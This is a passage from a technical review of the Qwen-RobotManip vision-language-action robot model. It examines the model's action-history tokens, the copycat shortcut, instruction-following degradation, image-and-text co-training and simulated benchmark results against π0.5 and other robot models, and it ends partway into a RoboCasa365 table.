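N_s turns the state into one token. N_a takes all the commands as one long list and produces several tokens. The labels are learned numbers that mark which chunk a token belongs to and its position within that chunk. If N_a produced four tokens, a history of one chunk would add five tokens to the input, plus those for the images.

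The team put the state and action tokens at the end of the backbone's input, after the images and the instruction, so that the model could relate the history to both. It also considered sending the tokens straight to the action expert, which would keep the backbone's input shorter, but published no scores for that alternative.

Each token in the backbone can take in information only from the tokens before it, so the current images and the instruction can draw on the past images but not on the past commands. Those commands can influence the movement only if the action expert attends directly to the history tokens. The team's main description of the expert doesn't specify which of its blocks attend to them.

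### The copying shortcut

Giving a model the robot's last movements can make the model worse, because it can learn to copy them. Suppose a ten-second demonstration of moving the red cup consists of ten chunks, and the arm does something new in only three of them. A model that repeats the previous chunk is nearly right in the other seven, so its training loss is low. But it gets the wrong movement when the gripper should close on the cup, change direction or let go, so the robot would push past the cup.

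Researchers call this the copycat problem, after *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). A later paper, *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), gives the example of a driving model that brakes late or not at all. It also notes that the loss is low on both training and validation data, so measuring prediction error on unseen demonstrations would not reveal the problem. Leaving past commands out of the input isn't enough to prevent it, because models commonly learn to recover those commands from past observations, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021).

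The Qwen team addresses this by drawing the history from a random point in the episode during training. While the model learns to lower the cup onto the tray, its history might come from the reach several seconds earlier. Copying that old chunk would produce the wrong movement, but it still contains information about how fast this robot moves and how it grips. When the model controls a working robot, it receives the most recent chunks.

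The team reports that without random sampling the model had a low training loss but poor task success. That matches the earlier research, but the technical report gives no figures for it. Random sampling also weakens the connection between past and future actions, so it could discard useful information, such as which side of an obstacle the arm has started to pass. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that recent diffusion policies, which are close relatives of flow-matching models, made too little use of this connection rather than too much. The researchers trained their models to predict past actions along with future ones, and long-context performance tripled.

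### Testing the prompt and the history

The team tested both mechanisms with an early checkpoint trained on less data. It fine-tuned each variant on RoboTwin's plain scenes and ran it under joint control, with one past chunk as the history. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Variant | Flow-matching steps | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4 | 71.2 | 54.2 | 62.7 |
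| Learned tag for the robot | 4 | 70.2 | 52.1 | 61.2 |
| Description in ordinary language | 4 | 71.7 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Structured prompt | 4 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Structured prompt and history | 4 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 63.3 |
| Structured prompt and history | 10 | 80.1 | 61.6 | 70.9 |
| Structured prompt and history | 20 | 79.8 | 62.1 | 71.0 |

The structured prompt did best of the three ways to describe the robot, scoring 2.5 points higher than the ordinary-language description. The team links this advantage to the frame-rate field, but the results table lists a frame rate of 15 for the ordinary-language description too, so the difference between the two probably comes from the format or from other fields.

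Adding history at four steps made the robot's motion jerky and lowered the average by 2.6 points. Increasing the steps to ten then raised the average by 7.6 points, to 70.9%. The team credits the history with the 5-point gain over the structured prompt's 65.9%.

This comparison is uneven because the higher-scoring run used both history and more steps. The table has no ten-step run without history. If such a run scored 66%, history would account for nearly all of the gain, but if it scored 69%, history would have added less than 2 points. The team writes that four steps were already sufficient without history because the motion was smooth. This suggests that extra steps would help little, but smooth motion doesn't guarantee the highest possible success rate. The team could have done the missing run without new training by changing a setting on a model it already had.

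In the final models, the context version scores about 9 points higher than the base version on the same average. The history probably accounts for much of the gap, but the technical report does not list how many steps each run took, so the same doubt applies.

It is also unclear why history should require more steps. The team says history makes the distribution of possible actions more complex, but extra information would normally narrow the choice. If the last chunk shows the arm passing a vase on the left, only one sensible route remains, which is the easy case for flow matching. Feedback is another possible cause, since a jerky chunk becomes part of the next input and may lead to another. *π0.7* runs on five steps with a history of images and joint positions, so history alone does not make ten necessary. But its action expert has 860 million parameters. Judging by the published dimensions,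 that is several times as many as Qwen-RobotManip's has, and the larger size may also help *π0.7* manage with fewer steps.

### What the history costs

The extra steps may not add much time. At π0's speed, six more would take about 16 milliseconds. The past images may add more, because one context chunk doubles the number of images the backbone has to process.

A more visible drawback appears at the start of an episode, when there is no history yet. The program fills the empty places with zeros, which resemble the record of a robot standing still. On physical robots, the team found that the model tends to hesitate before its first movement. This looks like a remnant of the copying shortcut, with the model copying the stillness that the zeros seem to show. Physical Intelligence removes all the history images from 30% of *π0.7*'s training samples, which gives that model practice at working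 without them. The Qwen team doesn't describe a similar step for its own history.

The context version is also not better everywhere:

| Simulated test | Base version | Context version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin Easy, joint control | 73.2% | 84.7% | +11.5 |
| RoboTwin Hard, joint control | 62.6% | 69.4% | +6.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 89.0% | 91.4% | +2.4 |
| RoboTwin-IF (following instructions) | 72.2% | 72.0% | −0.2 |
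| EBench | 45.6% | 43.6% | −2.0 |
| RoboCasa365 | 35.9% | 33.8% | −2.1 |

The drop on EBench may be due to chance. The benchmark has 794 test cases, and if each version attempted each case once, random variation would typically shift the difference between their scores by about 2.5 points. On RoboCasa365, the context version did worse on basic skills (63.9% against 68.6%) and on unfamiliar long tasks (11.2% against 14.9%), but better on familiar long tasks (22.6% against 20.1%). The team doesn't explain this pattern.

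In *HAMLET*, Koo, Choi and colleagues (2025) added a compressed history to Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and raised the best score on RoboCasa Kitchen, an earlier benchmark, from 64.1% to 66.4%. The gain was far larger on physical tasks that depend on memory, where the model scored 76.4%, about 47 points above the version without history. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends adding history only when a task needs it, because long histories slow the model down and can cause it to learn misleading cues.

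The Qwen team offers the base version for a quick response and the context version for more adaptation. Alibaba Cloud's list of headline results draws on both. The 91.4% on LIBERO-Plus and 69.4% on RoboTwin Hard come from the context version and the 45.6% on EBench comes from the base version, so a user could not get all three from the same model.

### Does the history identify the robot?

The team describes the history as an "implicit embodiment identifier". Two arms can respond differently to the same command, for example because one lags behind its target more than the other. The model might therefore infer what kind of arm it is controlling from a record of commands and positions, even if the prompt doesn't name the arm.

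The team bases this interpretation on the RoboTwin ablation, where history (with more steps) helped more than naming the robot did. But every trial in that ablation used the AgileX robot, as did the fine-tuning data, so better identification of the robot is an unlikely source of the gain. The team also points to LIBERO-Plus, where history raised the success rate from 75.5% to 83.9% when the robot started in an unfamiliar position. This is evidence that history helps with unfamiliar positions, but the arm was again the same. RoboTwin-XE, which replaces the AgileX arms with others, would be a natural test of the claim, but the team reports no result there for the context version.

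A simpler explanation is that history helps the model continue what it has started. The previous chunk shows which way the arm was going around the vase, so the next one is less likely to switch sides. This would help even if the model controlled only one robot.

Researchers can separate such explanations by changing the history and keeping everything else fixed. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) did this with a robot that had to return a block to its original tray. The model, Mem-0, was given 64 pairs of histories, each pair with the same current scene but calling for different trays. Its action changed in all 64 pairs, but it reliably chose the right tray for both histories in only 20. The same model had succeeded in all 20 ordinary trials of that task. A high success rate and a changed action are therefore both weak evidence that a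 model is using its history correctly.

Even irrelevant context can appear to help, and it can also hurt. In *Robota-Embed* (2026), a robot model scored 92.8% with a relevant reference video and 88.0% with a random one. A version with the same amount of extra training but no reference scored 86.4%, so about a quarter of the apparent gain did not depend on choosing a relevant video. The navigation study *MOON* (2026) found a deficit of 13.2 points with the robot's own history and 12.5 with history from a different scene, which suggests that the content of the history mattered little.

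A direct test for Qwen-RobotManip would be to replace the last chunk with one from another episode on the same robot, and then with one from a different robot. If the history serves to identify the robot, the first replacement should preserve most of the benefit and the second should remove it. If the history mainly helps the arm continue its current movement, both replacements should hurt performance.

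## Following the instruction instead of the scene

Fine-tuning can make a robot model better at its tasks but less responsive to instructions. Suppose a laboratory records demonstrations of two tasks with a stapler. In one, the stapler is alone on the table and the operator presses it. In the other, the operator moves the stapler onto a coloured pad beside it. A model can tell the tasks apart from the images alone, so it can match every demonstration without using the instruction. If someone then puts out both the stapler and the pad and asks the robot to press the stapler, it may move the stapler onto the pad instead.

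The training loss doesn't prevent this, because it only compares the predicted movement with the demonstrated one. When the picture already determines the movement, using the instruction as well can't lower the loss. The Qwen team calls the result "VLA-to-VA degradation", meaning a vision-language-action model has become a vision-action model. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* attributes it partly to small fine-tuning sets with few layouts and few ways of phrasing an instruction. Ordinary benchmarks tend not to reveal the problem, because their test scenes look like their training scenes.

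Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a scene gives away. They ask how uncertain the task remains to someone who has seen only the starting scene. If every task has equally many demonstrations, and K_s of the K tasks share scene s, the uncertainty in bits is:

H = Σ (K_s / K) · log₂ K_s

The sum runs over the scenes. In the stapler example, each scene has one task, so H is log₂ 1 = 0 and the words add no information. If both tasks started from the same scene, with the pad always present, H would be 1 bit and the robot could tell which task to do only from the words. Four standard suites of the LIBERO benchmark average 0.88 bits. The researchers' own benchmark has 3.78 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 14 equally likely tasks.

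*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot models by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction. The new instruction was to pick up a different object from the one paired with that scene in the training demonstrations. In simulation, the models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. π0.5 did best, but it went for the requested object in only 13.0% of these trials, and in 10.8% of trials on a physical robot.

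The instructions still had some influence. When Jiang and colleagues replaced π0.5's instructions with unrelated sentences, its success rate in RoboTwin's plain scenes fell from 72.8% to 48.9%. They could also recover the newly requested object from the models' internal activations, so the models had processed the object's name, but this information rarely determined where the arm went.

### Image-and-text data in pretraining

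The Qwen team's main countermeasure is to mix image-and-text data into pretraining. The roughly 28 million examples include captions, charts, puzzles, questions about pictures, and exercises in counting, locating objects, judging distances and reading printed text. Some are text only, and some are in other languages.

For these examples, the backbone predicts the answer one token at a time, as a chatbot does. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each correct token, and the team adds it to the flow-matching loss with a weight of 0.1:

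total loss = flow-matching loss + 0.1 · text loss

The team trains on robot data and image-and-text data at a ratio of 9 to 1, in separate batches, and multiplies the text loss by 0.1. If the model gives a correct token a probability of 50%, the text loss is 0.69, which adds 0.069 to the total. The image-and-text data is meant to preserve the backbone's knowledge, and the low weight is meant to keep that data from dominating the training. Multiplying the data's one-tenth share by its weight of 0.1 doesn't necessarily give its share of influence, because the text and robot losses differ in size.

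Most of this data teaches the backbone to recognize a stapler or understand "on top of". It contains no robot commands, so the model must learn from demonstrations to connect the word "press" with a pressing movement. That limits what we can expect from the countermeasure, since the models Jiang and colleagues tested had already encoded the object's name.

### Embodied reasoning data

To narrow this gap, part of the image-and-text mixture describes robot manipulation in words. The team has a stronger model, Qwen3.6-Plus, describe the scene at a given moment in a robot recording, estimate how far the task has progressed, and name the next action, such as reaching, pressing, inserting or handing over an object.

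A single moment often doesn't reveal what comes next. If the gripper is just above the stapler, it may be about to press it or pick it up. The team therefore gives Qwen3.6-Plus extra information:

- a summary of what has happened so far, which a model writes from earlier frames
- a summary of what happens next, based on six frames taken one second apart
- the moment's relative position in the recording, as a rough measure of progress

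Qwen3.6-Plus can use the later frames to name the action the robot took. The model being trained receives only the current camera images and the instruction, and learns to produce the same text. It therefore has to work out the next action from the scene and the instruction.

The team prompts Qwen3.6-Plus to write only what the current images and instruction support. This is hard to guarantee for the progress judgement, which must end by stating whether the task is complete. A stapler looks much the same before and after someone presses it, so a judgement that relies on earlier frames would train the model to guess. The technical report gives no error rate for these texts.

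The team also made two other kinds of example. In one, the model describes hand movements from four frames of a human video clip lasting 1.5 to 3 seconds. In the other, it predicts the future path of a hand or gripper as a list of points in the picture. All these examples are used only to train the backbone, and the model doesn't write out a plan when it controls a robot.

### The RoboTwin-IF benchmark

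To measure instruction following, the team built RoboTwin-IF on the RoboTwin simulator. It fine-tuned every model only on RoboTwin's plain scenes, then tested it with phrasings that were absent from the fine-tuning data. In the stapler suite, the pad is always on the table, whether the instruction is to press the stapler or move it. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Suite | What the instruction asks for | Qwen-RobotManip, base | Qwen-RobotManip, context | π0.5 | StarVLA | GR00T N1.7 |
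|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-Diverse-Object | lift one of four objects | 79 | 77 | 44 | 11 | 20 |
| Place-Relative | put one object beside or on top of another | 57 | 71 | 20 | 13 | 17 |
| Operate-Mic-Drawer | open a drawer with one arm and put a microphone in with the other | 42 | 33 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Operate-Stapler | press the stapler or move it onto the pad | 90 | 89 | 92 | 49 | 14 |
| Operate-Tabletop | ring a bell, press a stapler or pick up a named object | 93 | 90 | 66 | 74 | 32 |
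| Average of the five | | 72.2 | 72.0 | 47.4 | 29.4 | 16.6 |

The technical report gives π0.5 an average of 49.6%, but π0.5's five suite scores average 47.4%. Using 47.4% would widen Qwen-RobotManip's lead from 22.6 points to 24.8.

Alibaba Cloud writes that the result confirms "genuine language-conditioned control". The suites support this to different degrees. If the two stapler instructions are equally common, a model that reliably presses the stapler whatever the instruction will score 50%. StarVLA's 49% is consistent with this behavior but doesn't prove it. π0.5 and Qwen-RobotManip both score about 90%, so both must be using the verb. The stapler test illustrates the problem well, but Qwen-RobotManip has no advantage on it over π0.5, its main rival.

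Picking one of four objects is a better test of whether the model follows the instruction. A model that chose at random and never dropped anything would score 25%, far below Qwen-RobotManip's 79%. The drawer suite is weaker evidence about language because the goal is always to put the microphone in the drawer. A low score there may mean only that the robot couldn't open the drawer.

A success rate does not distinguish choosing the wrong object from failing to grasp the right one. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by giving half the credit for reaching the requested object and half for lifting it. In these tests, GR00T N1.7 reached the right object fairly often but rarely lifted it. Its 20% on Pick-Diverse-Object may therefore partly reflect poor grasping, and some of Qwen-RobotManip's lead may come from better grasping.

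Some drawer instructions also specify which arm should do what, but the technical report doesn't explain whether using the wrong arm counts as a failure. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores what the robot achieves separately from how it does it. It gives a robot six to twelve different instructions from the same starting scene, for example to press the same switches in a different order. All four systems tested, including π0.5, completed some tasks without following the instruction faithfully.

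The Qwen team designed RoboTwin-IF, chose its tasks and ran the comparisons. These outside groups did not test Qwen-RobotManip. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) says the team also uses the benchmark for its video model. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the name RoboTwin-IF to a different benchmark, also built on RoboTwin, so scores reported elsewhere under that name may not be from the Qwen team's benchmark.

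### How much the image-and-text data helps

The team tested the countermeasure by leaving the image-and-text data out of pretraining. In a further run, it kept the data in pretraining and added it to fine-tuning too. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Where the team used image-and-text data | LIBERO | RoboTwin Easy | RoboTwin Hard | RoboTwin-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, the default | 99.1 | 73.2 | 62.6 | 71.6 |
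| Neither stage | 98.2 | 66.5 | 54.4 | 64.6 |
| Both stages | 98.6 | 74.0 | 62.5 | 73.1 |

The default is the base version of Qwen-RobotManip, which scores 72.2% on RoboTwin-IF in the main results and 71.6% here. Several of the model's scores differ slightly between tables, so a gap of a point or less is weak evidence of a real difference.

Removing the data from pretraining lowers the score by 7.0 points on RoboTwin-IF, 6.7 on RoboTwin Easy and 8.2 on RoboTwin Hard. The loss isn't specific to following instructions, since it is largest on Hard, which changes the scenes but not the instructions. The data may help mainly by preserving the model's ability to interpret pictures, which would raise all three scores.

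Image-and-text data also can't explain most of the lead over π0.5. When trained without any, Qwen-RobotManip still scores about 17 points above π0.5's corrected average, even though π0.5's training included such data. Much of the difference must come from the robot data, the action format or the way each team fine-tuned its model.

Adding the data to fine-tuning raises the RoboTwin-IF score by only 1.5 points. The suite scores are whole numbers, which suggests 100 trials per suite. If so, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 2.5 points. The clearest gain is on reworded LIBERO-Plus instructions, where success rises from 86.9% to 93.9%.

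Outside results for this approach are less encouraging. Guo, Xie and colleagues combined another Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with the action network from GR00T. Before robot training, the Qwen model answered 19 of 20 questions about their scenes correctly, so it could identify what was on the table. After training, the combined model scored 67.9% for choosing the right target in familiar layouts, but only 6.3% when the objects had swapped places. Adding picture questions to the training did not help. They tried three different sets, and the score for swapped objects was between 0% and 3.5%.

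The researchers trained that model on only 800 demonstrations, so the result may not apply to a model with Qwen-RobotManip's pretraining. But it shows that a backbone can still answer questions about a scene while the arm goes to the wrong object.

### Mixing robot data into fine-tuning

When the team fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip only on RoboTwin's plain scenes, its instruction-following score on RoboTwin-IF started well above π0.5's and then declined as training continued. The comparison in the main results therefore depends on when the team stopped training each model.

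Longer training does not always have this effect. When Guo, Xie and colleagues extended π0.5's fine-tuning from 2,000 to 6,000 steps, its score for choosing the right target after objects had swapped places fell from 79.2% to 75.7%. Its score for new combinations of familiar words in an unchanged layout rose from 31.5% to 37.8%.

The Qwen team tried two ways to stop the decline. Making image-and-text data 10% of the fine-tuning mixture slowed it considerably. The team also added robot data of the kinds used in pretraining, from other simulators and similar physical robots, which made up 75% of all the robot data in the mixture. With this addition, the score kept rising during the period tested.

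Mixing in other data may help partly by delaying the decline in scores. If image-and-text data stays at 10%, RoboTwin demonstrations make up 22.5% of the mixture, so a model trained for 100,000 steps would have processed only as many RoboTwin samples as one trained on RoboTwin alone for 22,500 steps. According to the technical report, the peak score with mixed data is "comparable" to the peak without it. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning at the right moment might therefore work nearly as well, but finding that moment would require a test like RoboTwin-IF.

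### Is the shared format an "exclusive prerequisite"?

The team then repeated the mixed fine-tuning without the camera-frame delta pose, the shared format for gripper movements. The success rates on RoboTwin-IF were:

| Action format | Fine-tuning on RoboTwin alone | Mixed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full format, with the camera frame | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| Fixed-place format, without it | 35.0% | 0.0% |

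The team draws too strong a conclusion from the four scores when it calls the shared format the "exclusive prerequisite" for mixed fine-tuning and writes that the 0.0% "fundamentally proves" the model can't absorb mixed data without it.

A model that had merely stopped using the instruction would score above 0.0%. It could press the stapler every time, for example, and succeed whenever that was the task. Scoring zero across the benchmark suggests that the robot could no longer carry out the movements at all, so the result is little evidence about how the model handles language. Conflicting axes could be the cause, because the extra demonstrations outnumber RoboTwin's own by three to one. Another possible cause is an error in how the software scales or converts the commands.

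Control mode may also affect the comparison. The technical report does not specify the mode for these four runs. The 71.6% also appears in the image-and-text ablation, beside RoboTwin scores that match the joint-control results. But the team prepared the extra robot data for end-effector control, and in the data-scaling experiment the fixed-place format did worse under end-effector control than under joint control. If the 35.0% comes from end-effector control, the two results differ in control mode as well as format.

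The team would have to repeat the mixed fine-tuning under joint control to show that the format is necessary, and try other consistent formats, such as movements measured along the gripper's own axes, to show that it is the only one that works. Adding only image-and-text data to the fixed-place version would also help. That data contains no robot movements, so it can't conflict with the action format, and a score of zero would point to some other fault.

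The results do support the more limited claim that when most of the robot data in fine-tuning comes from other robots, the gripper movements in that data need to be compatible with those of the target robot.

There are also ways to restore instruction following without this format. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned OpenWAM, a model that predicts future video as well as movements, on demonstrations that paired the same starting scene with different instructions and actions. In scenes held out from training, its success rate on their own benchmark rose from 11.05% to 47.76%. For the stapler, this would mean leaving the pad on the table and recording both tasks from the same starting position.

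Their second method needs no new demonstrations. During training, the model also has to mark which part of the picture shows the object named in the instruction, and the researchers vary the instruction while keeping the picture the same. On LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of new instructions in familiar scenes, the method raised OpenWAM's success rate from 5.1% to 65.1%.

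## Tests in simulation under changed conditions

The Qwen team's simulated benchmarks mostly vary the surroundings, for example by moving the camera, cluttering the table or setting a new task in a kitchen, although RoboTwin-IF varies the instruction. The team relies on these out-of-distribution tests because it believes the usual benchmarks can't show whether pretraining on robot data helped.

For every benchmark, the team first fine-tuned the model on that benchmark's own demonstrations. It also tested a from-scratch version, which has the same network and the same vision-language backbone but no robot pretraining. The success rates, in per cent, were:

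| Benchmark | Base version | Context version | From-scratch version | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.6 |
| RoboTwin, standard, Easy / Hard | 93.4 / 92.5 | 93.7 / 94.0 | 88.7 / 88.4 | 82.7 / 76.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 89.0 | 91.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 |
| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, Hard, joint control | 62.6 | 69.4 | 22.6 | 47.9 |
| RoboCasa365 | 35.9 | 33.8 | not reported | 16.9 |
| EBench | 45.6 | 43.6 | not reported | 27.1 |

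Without from-scratch results for RoboCasa365 and EBench, those two benchmarks can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the model's design.

### Standard benchmarks and pretraining

LIBERO has four suites of ten single-arm tasks, and developers usually run each task 50 times. RoboTwin has 50 two-arm tasks, each with 100 trials in plain scenes (Easy) and 100 in scenes with random clutter, lighting, backgrounds and table heights (Hard). *WAMotor* (2026) describes both designs. RoboTwin's standard protocol uses demonstrations from both plain and randomized scenes for fine-tuning, according to *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026). The Hard scenes therefore contain only kinds of change that also appear in the fine-tuning data.

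The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* argues that a model can do well on standard tests by memorizing patterns. Its main example is StarVLA, which had no large-scale robot pretraining but scores 85.7% on standard RoboTwin Easy, more than π0.5. It scores 10.6% on RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, where the team fine-tunes models only on plain scenes and tests them in randomized ones. The team also prefers the second test because a laboratory that adopts a robot model has a few demonstrations from its own workspace, not thousands from the conditions the model will face.

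The drop from 85.7% to 10.6% changes both the fine-tuning data and the test scenes. The technical report's other scores separate the two:

| Fine-tuning scenes | Test scenes | StarVLA | π0.5 | From-scratch version | Base version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and randomized | Plain | 85.7 | 82.7 | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| Plain and randomized | Randomized | 87.3 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| Plain only | Plain | 58.1 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
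| Plain only | Randomized | 10.6 | 47.9 | 22.6 | 62.6 |

Without the randomized demonstrations, StarVLA scores 27.6 points lower even in plain scenes, perhaps because it has less training data. With that same reduced training, its score falls from 58.1% in plain scenes to 10.6% in randomized ones. StarVLA beats π0.5 by 10.5 points on standard Hard but trails it by 37.3 on Clean2Rand Hard, so someone choosing a model by its standard score could easily pick the wrong one for changed conditions.

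But the team's claim that pretraining contributes "negligible transferable value" under standard testing is too strong. The base version beats the from-scratch version by 4.7 points on standard Easy and 4.1 on standard Hard. The gain on Easy removes about two fifths of the failures. With 100 trials per task, chance would typically shift the difference by only about 0.6 points. Standard RoboTwin can evidently show the effect of pretraining when the rest of the model stays the same. It is a poor way to compare different companies' models, because differences in design and fine-tuning can easily outweigh 4 or 5 points.

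LIBERO is less informative because nearly every model scores close to 100%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports averages between 96.5% and 98.1% for six models, and some of the gaps between them are smaller than the variation between runs of a single model. Qwen-RobotManip scores 99.2%, the same score its team lists for Being-H0.7, an earlier model.

### What robot pretraining adds

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, which are used only for testing. Clean2Rand applies four kinds of change to RoboTwin, each separately and then, in the Hard setting, all together. The team also used Clean2Rand in its experiments on action formats, training data and history.

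The table gives success rates in per cent for each separate change, with joint control for Qwen-RobotManip on Clean2Rand:

| Change | StarVLA | From scratch | Base | Gain from pretraining | Context | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus: starting pose | 49.8 | 44.9 | 75.5 | +30.6 | 83.9 | 73.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus: camera position | 52.5 | 70.4 | 87.2 | +16.8 | 89.9 | 78.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus: sensor noise | 73.0 | 84.4 | 97.7 | +13.3 | 97.9 | 89.0 |
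| LIBERO-Plus: object layout | 76.9 | 79.1 | 87.3 | +8.2 | 87.5 | 84.5 |
| LIBERO-Plus: background | 95.7 | 95.5 | 97.7 | +2.2 | 99.9 | 94.1 |
| LIBERO-Plus: lighting | 95.7 | 95.8 | 96.6 | +0.8 | 98.6 | 96.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus: wording | 88.5 | 88.1 | 85.6 | −2.5 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Clean2Rand: clutter | 24.2 | 24.6 | 61.3 | +36.7 | 75.4 | 57.9 |
| Clean2Rand: background | 27.1 | 60.6 | 74.6 | +14.0 | 82.4 | 67.0 |
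| Clean2Rand: table height | 48.4 | 63.6 | 71.0 | +7.4 | 79.5 | 67.6 |
| Clean2Rand: lighting | 50.9 | 70.7 | 68.4 | −2.3 | 84.2 | 69.2 |

Pretraining helps most when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose or there are extra objects on the table. It helps very little when the lighting or the wording of the instructions changes. The team offers the sensible explanation that the backbone has already learned from images taken in varied light and text phrased in many ways. Those images and text don't teach it how to move an arm from an unfamiliar pose.

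This explanation fits backgrounds less well. The backbone seems to handle background changes on LIBERO-Plus, but on Clean2Rand, pretraining adds 14 points, and StarVLA falls from 58.1% in plain scenes to 27.1%. This may be because every Clean2Rand fine-tuning scene has the same white background, so fine-tuning doesn't train a model to ignore it.

Clutter causes most of the base version's difficulty on Clean2Rand. The base version scores 61.3% with clutter alone and 62.6% with all four changes, so the other three changes don't measurably lower its score further. Adding those three changes lowers π0.5's score from 57.9% to 47.9%. The two models score about the same in plain scenes.

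The 21.5-point lead over π0.5 that the team reports on Clean2Rand Hard belongs to the context version. The base version leads by 14.7 points.

Pretraining slightly reduces Qwen-RobotManip's ability to handle reworded instructions. StarVLA has the best score in the team's table, 88.5%, ahead of both pretrained versions of Qwen-RobotManip. Mixing image-and-text data into fine-tuning more than makes up for the drop caused by pretraining.

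The team's LIBERO-Plus table also omits RLDX-1, a strong rival that appears in its RoboCasa365 table. *REKI* (Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues, 2026) lists RLDX-1's published overall score as 86.7%. RLDX-1 scores 91.8% with changed starting poses and 92.2% with changed wording, both higher than the corresponding scores for either version of Qwen-RobotManip. The context version leads RLDX-1 by 4.7 points overall, compared with the 7.0-point lead over π0.5 that the team reports.

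### An outside check on the pretraining claim

Marrie and colleagues, most of them at the French research institutes Kyutai and Inria, built a model that copies several parts of Qwen-RobotManip. REKI has an action expert of the same dimensions, a smaller backbone from the same Qwen3.5 family and about half as many parameters in total. It receives a short history of past frames. They also trained it with and without robot pretraining, which allows a direct comparison:

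| Test | Qwen-RobotManip, from scratch → base | REKI, from scratch → pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, camera position | 70.4 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 93.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus, starting pose | 44.9 → 75.5 | 63.9 → 75.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 78.3 → 89.0 | 86.1 → 90.4 |
| Clean2Rand, clutter | 24.6 → 61.3 | 27.5 → 57.8 |
| Clean2Rand, Hard | 22.6 → 62.6 | 26.3 → 48.7 |
| Clean2Rand, average of six settings | 52.3 → 68.5 | 52.0 → 65.8 |

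The results for starting poses and clutter are consistent with the Qwen team's, but the camera results are not. Yuan and colleagues write that coping with new viewpoints specifically requires large-scale robot pretraining, yet REKI scores 94.4% without any, higher than even the context version of Qwen-RobotManip.

Marrie and colleagues traced most of this to how they fine-tuned the model. During training, they randomly withheld cameras and varied the colours and cropping of the images. The camera score fell by 21.5 points when they stopped withholding cameras and by 23.6 when they stopped varying the images. They suggest that withholding cameras probably taught the model to act from the wrist camera alone. LIBERO-Plus alters only the external camera's picture, so its changes have little effect on a model that can manage without that picture. Relying on the wrist camera may also help with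 sensor noise, which affects only the external camera. A high camera score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model understands space from new viewpoints.

REKI also bears on the team's thesis about a shared action format, because it is another model that gained a lot from pooled data without a common physical format. Marrie and colleagues corrected sign errors and put rotations into one form, but otherwise kept each dataset's own way of commanding the robot and used the prompt to identify it. Pretraining on this mixture still added 13.8 points to the Clean2Rand average, compared with 16.2 for Qwen-RobotManip. Qwen-RobotManip gained much more on the Hard setting, 40.0 points against 22.4, possibly because of its shared format, synthesized data or larger backbone.

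The Qwen team doesn't state how long it trained its from-scratch version. Marrie and colleagues gave theirs about twice as many fine-tuning steps as the pretrained model, to let it catch up. If the Qwen team didn't do the same, part of its larger gain may come from a weaker baseline.

In October 2026, Marrie and colleagues reported that REKI had the highest LIBERO-Plus score in their comparison, but they included only the base version of Qwen-RobotManip. The context version scored 91.4%, one point above REKI's 90.4%, though that lead is too small to mean much. On Clean2Rand Hard, Qwen-RobotManip remains well ahead, with 69.4% for the context version against 48.7%. On standard RoboTwin, ABot-M0.5 has scored slightly higher than Qwen-RobotManip, with 94.0% on Easy and 94.2% on Hard.

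### EBench: two arms on a moving base

EBench, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a simulated robot with two arms on a mobile base. Its 794 test cases cover 26 types of indoor task and are scored by success rate and by a process score that credits partial progress. The base version of Qwen-RobotManip succeeds in 45.6% of cases and has a process score of 60, while π0.5 succeeds in 27.1% and has a process score of 41.

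Most of that lead comes from dexterous tabletop tasks, where the base version reaches 50.0% and the best rival, π0, only 15.7%. On simple pick-and-place, X-VLA is much closer, with 50.0% to the base version's 56.5%. The base version completes only 29.9% of long tasks but has a process score of 55 on them, so it often gets through much of a task before failing.

EBench also changes the background, the instruction, the objects, or all three at once. The base version scores between 44.5% and 46.8% in all four settings, while π0.5 falls from 34.6% with new backgrounds to 23.3% with everything changed. The small differences between the base version's scores are probably chance, since each setting has about 200 cases and a score could easily move by 3 or 4 points. Combining the changes lowers its score no more than making them separately. The Qwen team treats the flat scores as strong evidence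 of robustness, but it reports no score for unchanged conditions, so the results don't show how much the changes lower the success rate.

### RoboCasa365 and the models that overtook it

*RoboCasa365* is a collection of 365 everyday tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, with more than 600 hours of human demonstrations. The robot is a Franka arm on a mobile base. The standard test uses 50 tasks, which *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) divides into 18 single skills, 16 longer tasks that appear in training and 16 that don't. The last group requires a model to combine familiar skills in new ways.

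This is also the benchmark where later models have changed the picture most. The success rates, in per cent, are:

| Model | Overall | Longer tasks, unseen | Longer tasks, seen | Single skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
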